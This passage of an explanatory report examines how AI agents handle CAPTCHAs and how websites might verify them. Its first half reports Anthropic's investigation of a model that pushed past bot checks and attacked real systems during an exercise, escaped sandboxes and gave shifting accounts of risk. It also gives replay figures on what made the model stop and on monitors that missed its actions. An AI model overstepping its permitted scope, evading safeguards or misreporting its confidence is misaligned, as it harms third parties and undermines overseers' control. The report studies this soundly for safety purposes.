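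According to InternetUA, the model got through by making its decisions faster. But the site was relaying another news agency's report, and the article contradicts itself, since its introduction says the bot protection stopped the model. The account does agree with Anthropic's that the model registered and published. The CAPTCHAs only delayed it, possibly for most of a day.

The model's persistence mattered more than its poor performance on these puzzles. Even a model that solved only 5% of puzzles in time would have a 95% chance of passing within sixty independent attempts, if the website allowed that many.

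Mythos 5 did not stop early at a bot check, though an agent that believed CAPTCHAs were hard for machines might have. A commenter on Schneier's blog wondered whether models do badly at CAPTCHAs because their training texts describe the tests that way.

### What made the model stop in replays

In July, Anthropic considered the incident closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. By September it instead described two faults in the model: reasoning biased towards whatever allowed it to continue, and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of the task. It changed its view largely because of replays, in which researchers cut the transcript off at a chosen point, altered something and let the model continue from there many times.

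In one set of replays, researchers added a message saying that only the systems and accounts named in the task were in scope. When this reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped at once in 90% of the replays. That rate fell to 55% with one turn between the reminder and the decision, 45% with two, and 40% with three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which a few steps of the model's own activity can override an instruction it would otherwise follow.

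This matters for developers who put a CAPTCHA rule in the system instructions, because an agent reads those at the start and may not reach a CAPTCHA until dozens of steps later. If the same effect applies, having the software repeat the rule when a CAPTCHA appears would work best. But the replays don't establish this for ordinary browsing. They began near harmful actions, when the model had already committed to a plan, and a system instruction may influence the model more than a message in the middle of a session.

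Making the model suspect that the target was real had much less effect than the reminder. In another set of replays, the researchers added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine security certificates. When the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, these signs raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as before. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet made a clear difference. The model then never went ahead with the original upload, though in 22% of the replays it searched for a simulated site to use instead.

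So the model had some disposition to avoid attacking systems that it knew were real, but it avoided finding out whether they were. When the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, so the model was able to recognise the real internet. During the incident, it had clearly labelled only about 1% of the evidence that way. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was consciously misleading anyone, but its stated confidence shifted with the circumstances. When the researchers described a question about harm as a private note that the operators would not read, the model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers instead of 13%.

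One of the replays began at the bot check. The researchers asked the model how likely it was that PyPI was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it lowered the figure to 1–2%, said that opening a throwaway account was not the harmful part, and promised to abort if it met identity verification that looked genuine. In the original run, however, it had carried on when registration required a phone number. This is a reason not to rely on what an agent says it would do at a check.

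Software outside the model might have done better. Anthropic tested the checker that Claude Code uses when it works without asking for approval at each step, and found that it would have blocked 66% of the model's actions. In a small number of replays, the model often tried something similar after a block, and the checker blocked that too. A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of the actions. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The monitor is also a language model, and the reasoning had led it to treat everything as simulated.

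### Do newer models stop more often?

Anthropic replayed the same transcript with other models and also built new simulated tests. The table shows the results for five models. The replay column gives the share of replays in which the model did not go ahead at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. The next column gives the share of simulated hacking exercises in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. The last column gives the share of other coding tasks in which the model tried to escape its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

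| Model | Did not go ahead in the replay | Severe harm in simulated exercises | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 80% | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 23% | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | about 85% | 33% | 0% |

The newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but models haven't improved steadily. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, caused severe harm in 21% of the simulated exercises, less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, so Mythos 5 looks more like an exception than part of a trend.

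Opus 5 stopped in every one of these replays but caused severe harm in almost a third of the exercises. A replay tests a single decision, while an exercise gives the model many chances to go wrong. Replay results also depend on which transcript is used. In a replay of another incident, in which an unreleased model broke into outside systems, Opus 5 almost always went ahead.

Anthropic gives several reasons for caution about these results. In the replays, each model was continuing from steps a different model had taken. In the exercises, an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed setting. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic also doesn't know how often ordinary use produces the conditions that led to harm, such as an impossible task.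 None of the three columns measures what a model does at a CAPTCHA.

### Training a model to accept a dead end

Anthropic did not find a single cause for the behaviour of Mythos 5, but it had trained the model on some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible. The model earned its reward on these tasks only by accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. A CAPTCHA that an agent is not allowed to solve is the same kind of obstacle.

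Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and also penalised the second for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on the safety tests of the time, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it further on a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 (least biased reasoning) to 10 (most biased), this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

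A developer might end up with an agent that doesn't stop at bot checks because users like an assistant that finishes the job without bothering them. Handing a CAPTCHA to the user interrupts them, so training that penalizes unnecessary questions could discourage it, unless the training makes clear that asking at a CAPTCHA is necessary.

Training on imitation websites may also have contributed. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its environment wasn't real. Most of these episodes involved operating mock websites or programs, some with faults that made the intended solution impossible. The model then tried workarounds such as guessing passwords or bypassing logins and warnings. The sites were in fact fake, but Anthropic suspects that so much training in simulations inclines models to assume they are in one whenever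 they are unsure.

A model also needs some way to stop. In the incident with the unreleased model, the trouble began after its assigned target shut down. In replays, the researchers told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, and it always ended the task within four turns of finding the target gone. In a fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the session going. It tried to abort seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's computer. For a browser agent, the equivalent would be a working way to hand off the task and permission to leave it unfinished.

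### How often do agents stop?

In October 2026, Anthropic reported more cases from its evaluations and internal use in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. These cases make the PyPI incident look less like a one-off, but they don't give an attempt rate, because a company that searches its records for misbehaviour finds the times an agent carried on and has no reason to count the times it stopped. Restrictions also include more than bot checks.

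In its test of CAPTCHA-solving, Roundtable told its agents to complete the CAPTCHA on Google's demonstration page, so the results don't show what they do when a puzzle interrupts another task. The agents also lacked the main reason to stop, since Google put the page there for people to try out the CAPTCHA.

The recorded refusals are informative but cover few situations. In tests by Ousat and colleagues, Comet declined to fill in the login forms. It had passed no checks, so its refusals don't show that it would have stopped at one it could pass. A Claude-based agent refused the same CAPTCHA 20 times, which shows that an agent can be consistent, but not how it would respond to a different puzzle or a more insistent user.

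Researchers replayed another incident and varied how clearly a website refused access. In the original incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was given a fictional target in an exercise, but found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked it. When nothing was changed in the replay, the model took some action against the company's site in about 69% of cases. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). Adding a notice from the site itself that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions only read data. An explicit ban from the operator of the exercise cut it to zero.

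Opus 4.7 had generally accepted that the company was real, but assumed it had permission. The notice corrected that assumption, which a CAPTCHA doesn't do, because it tests whether the visitor is human and leaves the agent to infer that programs are unwelcome. The replay was of a hacking exercise, so a notice might work better or worse on an agent booking a table.

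## What can websites rely on instead of puzzles?

A CAPTCHA can only sort visitors into people and programs, and it no longer does that reliably. A restaurant that takes bookings online may care more about which company's agent is visiting, or whether the same person has already reserved ten tables. Websites can use other methods to find this out, though some work only if the agent cooperates.

### Which agent is this?

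Every browser sends websites a line of text, called a user-agent string, that names the software. Anybody can write anything there, so a scraper can call itself ChatGPT. The AI Agent Index reports that the real ChatGPT agent has sent a string that looks like ordinary Chrome's.

Web Bot Auth adds a cryptographic signature, which is much harder to fake. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, building on an existing standard called HTTP Message Signatures. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, adopted it as a working-group draft on 1 September 2026, so the details may still change. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the procedure, which for OpenAI's agent works like this:

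1. OpenAI creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on chatgpt.com.
2. Before each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign a few facts, such as the website's address, an expiry time and where to find the public key.
3. The agent sends the signature along with the request.
4. The website, or a security company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can keep a copy of the key for later requests.
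5. If the signature is valid, the website applies whatever rule its owner has chosen for that agent.

A valid signature shows that somebody with OpenAI's private key signed the request, but not that the agent is well behaved or that its user authorised what it is doing. Somebody who intercepts a signature may be able to reuse it on the same website, so the draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

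A website can make an exception for an agent that signs its requests, though signing doesn't help the agent pass as human. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that the company's own hosted browser signs its requests and always gets a bot score of 1, which marks it as automated. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* tells website owners how to make an exception for its agent with four security services. Vercel needs no extra configuration, while the other three have a setting the owner can change. OpenAI encourages some websites to let its agent through at sign-in and checkout, where bot checks are common.

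By late 2026, several well-known agents signed at least some of their requests. Fingerprint's directory *AI agent bots* lists 20 agents and related tools. It marks two as verified and nine as signed, including ChatGPT agent, Manus and Grok Bot. It labels the other nine "unknown", including OpenAI's Codex and three versions of Claude Code.

Even an agent that signs its requests may not sign every one. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* said in June 2026 that Google was signing only some of its agent's requests. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) cites a security researcher who said that Meta began signing a small share of requests from its personal agent, Muse, around 12 October. Meta had not announced the change. Fingerprint's directory still listed Muse as unknown in late November, perhaps because Meta was signing so few of the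 agent's requests.

A website can't turn away every visitor without a signature, because people's browsers don't sign either. Meunier and Major state that a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is automated, human or evading anything. Unsigned agents are hardest to tell from people when they run in their users' own browsers. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, warns that such an agent may look exactly like a logged-in customer.

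Some developers also have a reason not to identify their agents, since websites could then block them. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity then declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). A signature would have made blocking even easier. If websites use signatures mainly to keep agents out, developers will probably stop signing, so the method depends on enough websites rewarding agents that identify themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that, at the end of 2025, most of the 30 widely used agents it examined did not disclose by default that they were AI.

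Signatures also identify the agent's operator, not its user. If one ChatGPT user reserves every table in a restaurant, the owner sees only OpenAI's signature, and blocking it would shut out every other customer who uses ChatGPT. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this as a general problem with agents that stand between a website and its users. One remedy is a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that identifies an account without revealing the user's name. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that such a code lets a website act against a single account behind a shared agent.

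Web Bot Auth doesn't stop an agent that chooses not to comply. It can leave out the signature, or sign under a new address after a website blocks the old one. It may also sign and still get around a CAPTCHA. Browserbase, the hosting company whose software solved Google's CAPTCHA in Willison's demonstration, is one of the nine that Fingerprint lists as signed. Websites can still use the signatures to catch impostors, such as a scraper that claims to be ChatGPT.

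### Is there a person behind this?

A website may not care which software a visitor uses as long as a real person is responsible for it. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed showing this with a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. A government or another trusted organisation checks the person once, perhaps face to face, and issues the credential to their phone.

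The proposal's two main requirements are that the issuer gives each person only one credential and that nobody can use it to track the person across the internet. To prevent tracking, the phone creates a different pseudonym for each website. It shows the website that the pseudonym belongs to somebody with a valid credential by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The website can't find out the person's name or match the pseudonym with those the person uses on other sites, even if it compares records with the issuer.

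The same person always gets the same pseudonym on the same website. If an email provider allowed one account per pseudonym, somebody who wanted ten thousand accounts would need the credentials of ten thousand people. A CAPTCHA can't impose such a limit, because one hired worker can solve thousands of them.

However, a person can lend the credential to an agent, or log in with it and then let the agent take over. Adler and colleagues saw some of this as useful, since an agent could use a credential to show that it acts for a real person. The credential then still shows that it was issued to a real person, but no longer that a person is at the keyboard. That may be enough for a restaurant that only wants to prevent hoarding, but probably not for an online poll or a dating site.

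People could also sell the use of their credentials, as they now sell CAPTCHA solutions. A worker can solve many CAPTCHAs but would have only one pseudonym to sell on each website, and nothing left to sell there if the website banned it. The price would probably be well above the fraction of a cent that a CAPTCHA solution costs, but perhaps still low enough that someone would pay it to get a valuable account.

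The closest large deployment is World, formerly Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to make sure nobody registers twice. It had verified more than 10 million people by 2025, far too few for an ordinary website to require it of every visitor. Governments could reach many more people. A 2024 EU regulation requires member countries to offer residents a digital identity wallet by about the end of 2026, and these wallets could carry similar proofs.

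Device attestation is already much more widely available, but it proves less. Apple introduced Private Access Tokens in 2022 for iPhones, iPads and Macs. When a website requests a token, the device contacts Apple, which checks a certificate stored in the device's security chip and whether the Apple account is in good standing. If both checks pass, another company, such as Cloudflare, issues the token. The device then passes it to the website, which may let the visitor skip the CAPTCHA.

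Under this system, Apple knows which device is involved but not which website it is visiting, and the website can check only that the token is valid. The company that issues the token signs it without seeing its final form, like signing a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so it can't recognise the token later and trace it to a device.

A token proves that a genuine device made the request, but not that a person was using the device, so an agent running in Safari on its user's Mac can get the same token as the user. An agent on a rented server can't get one unless its operator connects it to a real Apple device. Like reputation scores, device attestation therefore treats two equally compliant agents differently because of where they run.

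Attestation works against an agent that doesn't comply mainly by raising its operator's costs. A spammer can buy a rack of old iPhones, but each one costs far more than a CAPTCHA solution, and Apple can limit how many tokens each phone gets. The method also gives a few device makers a lot of influence over who can use the web. Google proposed a similar system for Chrome, Web Environment Integrity, in 2023 and dropped it later that year after critics objected that websites could use it to block particular browsers.

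### What does each visit cost?

A website can also limit abuse without identifying anybody, by requiring a little computing time or money for each visit. The amount hardly matters for one visit but adds up over a million.

Proof of work requires a visitor's browser to do a calculation before the website grants access. Dwork and Naor proposed the idea in 1992 as a defence against junk email, several years before the first CAPTCHAs. The website sends the browser a random piece of text. The browser adds a number to it, puts the result through a fixed scrambling function, and tries new numbers until the output begins with a required number of binary zeros, d. This takes 2ᵈ attempts on average. With d = 20, the browser needs about a million attempts, while the website can check the answer with a single calculation. Anubis, a free program released in 2025, uses this method to protect websites from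 AI crawlers.

The table compares proof of work with other costs. It assumes a calculation that takes one second on a processor rented for 4 cents an hour, and human solvers who charge $2 per thousand CAPTCHAs. The payment and the daily limit are also illustrative.

| Obstacle | One visit | A million visits |
|---|---|---|
| One-second calculation | about 0.001 cents | 278 processor-hours, about $11 |
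| CAPTCHA solved by hired workers | 0.2 cents | $2,000 |
| Payment of 1 cent | 1 cent | $10,000 |
| Limit of 100 visits a day per identity | free | 10,000 identities for one day, or one identity for 27 years |

Proof of work is very cheap to get past. To make it as expensive as the hired workers, a website would have to set a calculation that takes three minutes, or longer on an old phone. Few people would wait that long to book a table. An AI company can easily afford the $11, so Anubis's effect on crawlers probably depends partly on how many of them don't run the page's program at all. A browser agent does run it, so it passes without having to decide whether it should.

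Payment can be much more effective because it costs the visitor money without taking up their time. In July 2025 Cloudflare introduced pay per crawl, which lets a website quote an AI crawler a price for a page and withhold the page unless the crawler pays. There is plenty of traffic to charge for. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* reports that training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. It also reports that people now account for less than half of internet traffic, though much of the rest comes from crawlers and other programs, not agents carrying out tasks for people.

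A crawler can avoid the charge by pretending to be a person, unless the website charges people too. A restaurant, for example, could take a deposit for each booking and return it when the diners arrive. The deposit would discourage both people and programs from hoarding bookings, but it would also put off customers who can't spare the money.

Rate limits don't inconvenience ordinary visitors, but the website needs something to count. If it counts network addresses, an attacker can rent more. If it counts Web Bot Auth signatures, an uncooperative agent can create new ones, and millions of legitimate users may share the same one. Personhood credentials would be much harder to multiply. An attacker would then need 10,000 people willing to lend their credentials to make the million visits in the table.

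Websites can also add safeguards to the actions visitors take. Loosemore recommends a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything serious, a receipt, and a way to undo the result. These measures help even if the website can't recognise an agent, because they apply to people and programs alike. The confirmation request has to reach the customer outside the browser, such as by a message to their phone, because an agent controlling the browser could click "yes" itself. None of these measures keeps agents out, so they don't help a website that wants only human visitors.

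### What may the site enforce?

A website's owner can also go to court. American courts have considered bot checks under several kinds of law, and a company may win under one and lose under another.

*Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies* (2007) came closest to deciding whether a program may solve a CAPTCHA. RMG sold software that ticket brokers used to get past Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA and buy tickets in bulk. A federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order a judge can make before trial if one side is likely to win. The judge found that the CAPTCHA probably counted as an access control on copyrighted pages, so selling a tool to get around it probably broke the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. RMG had probably also broken the website's terms of use, the judge found. RMG later stopped defending itself and Ticketmaster won by default, so no trial tested these findings.

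Prosecutors have also treated getting past CAPTCHAs as a crime. In 2010, a federal judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss charges against the operators of Wiseguy Tickets, who used programs to get past CAPTCHAs and buy tickets for resale. Three of them then pleaded guilty, so again there was no trial.

The US Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 forbids people to circumvent a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits or its rules about the order of sales. The Federal Trade Commission brought its first cases under the law in 2021, against three New York brokers, who settled. The law is aimed at bulk buying but sets no minimum number of tickets, so a person whose agent solves a CAPTCHA to buy two seats might break it if the CAPTCHA helps enforce those limits or rules. The commission seems unlikely to bring such a case.

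Outside ticketing, companies have often relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law that prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), an appeals court ruled that collecting public profiles probably didn't break this law, even though LinkedIn had objected and tried to block it. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, so the written terms protected LinkedIn better than the blocks did.

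More recent lawsuits over scraping have returned to Ticketmaster's copyright argument. In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi, a company that sells copies of search results, alleging that it had bypassed a system designed to keep out automated searches. Reddit had made similar allegations against SerpApi and Perplexity two months earlier. These are allegations, not rulings, so they show only how the companies want the law interpreted.

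*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the most important case so far for agents that act for a user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal computer-crime law and its California equivalent. Amazon claims that Perplexity broke an earlier agreement to pause agentic shopping and disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. On 9 March 2026, a judge ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's website. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that an appeals court paused the order a week later, so it never took effect.

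On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the order because Perplexity's customers were probably the ones accessing Amazon. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the computer-crime law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). According to the judges' description, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The assistant therefore depends on both the user and the company, so a case about an agent that runs entirely on its developer's servers might end differently.

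Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). This left the August ruling in place, but that ruling covered only the temporary order and didn't end the lawsuit.

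The decision helps developers of similar agents, but it doesn't establish a right to solve CAPTCHAs, because the judges left open liability under other laws, according to Retail Insight Network. A website could still argue, as Ticketmaster did, that an agent's developer provides a tool for getting around an access control.

A website's owner can sue a company that refuses to comply, if the owner can find the company and afford the lawsuit. Suing is much less useful against an anonymous spammer in another country. Even against a company as easy to find as Perplexity, Amazon spent ten months fighting over a temporary order and didn't get one that took effect.
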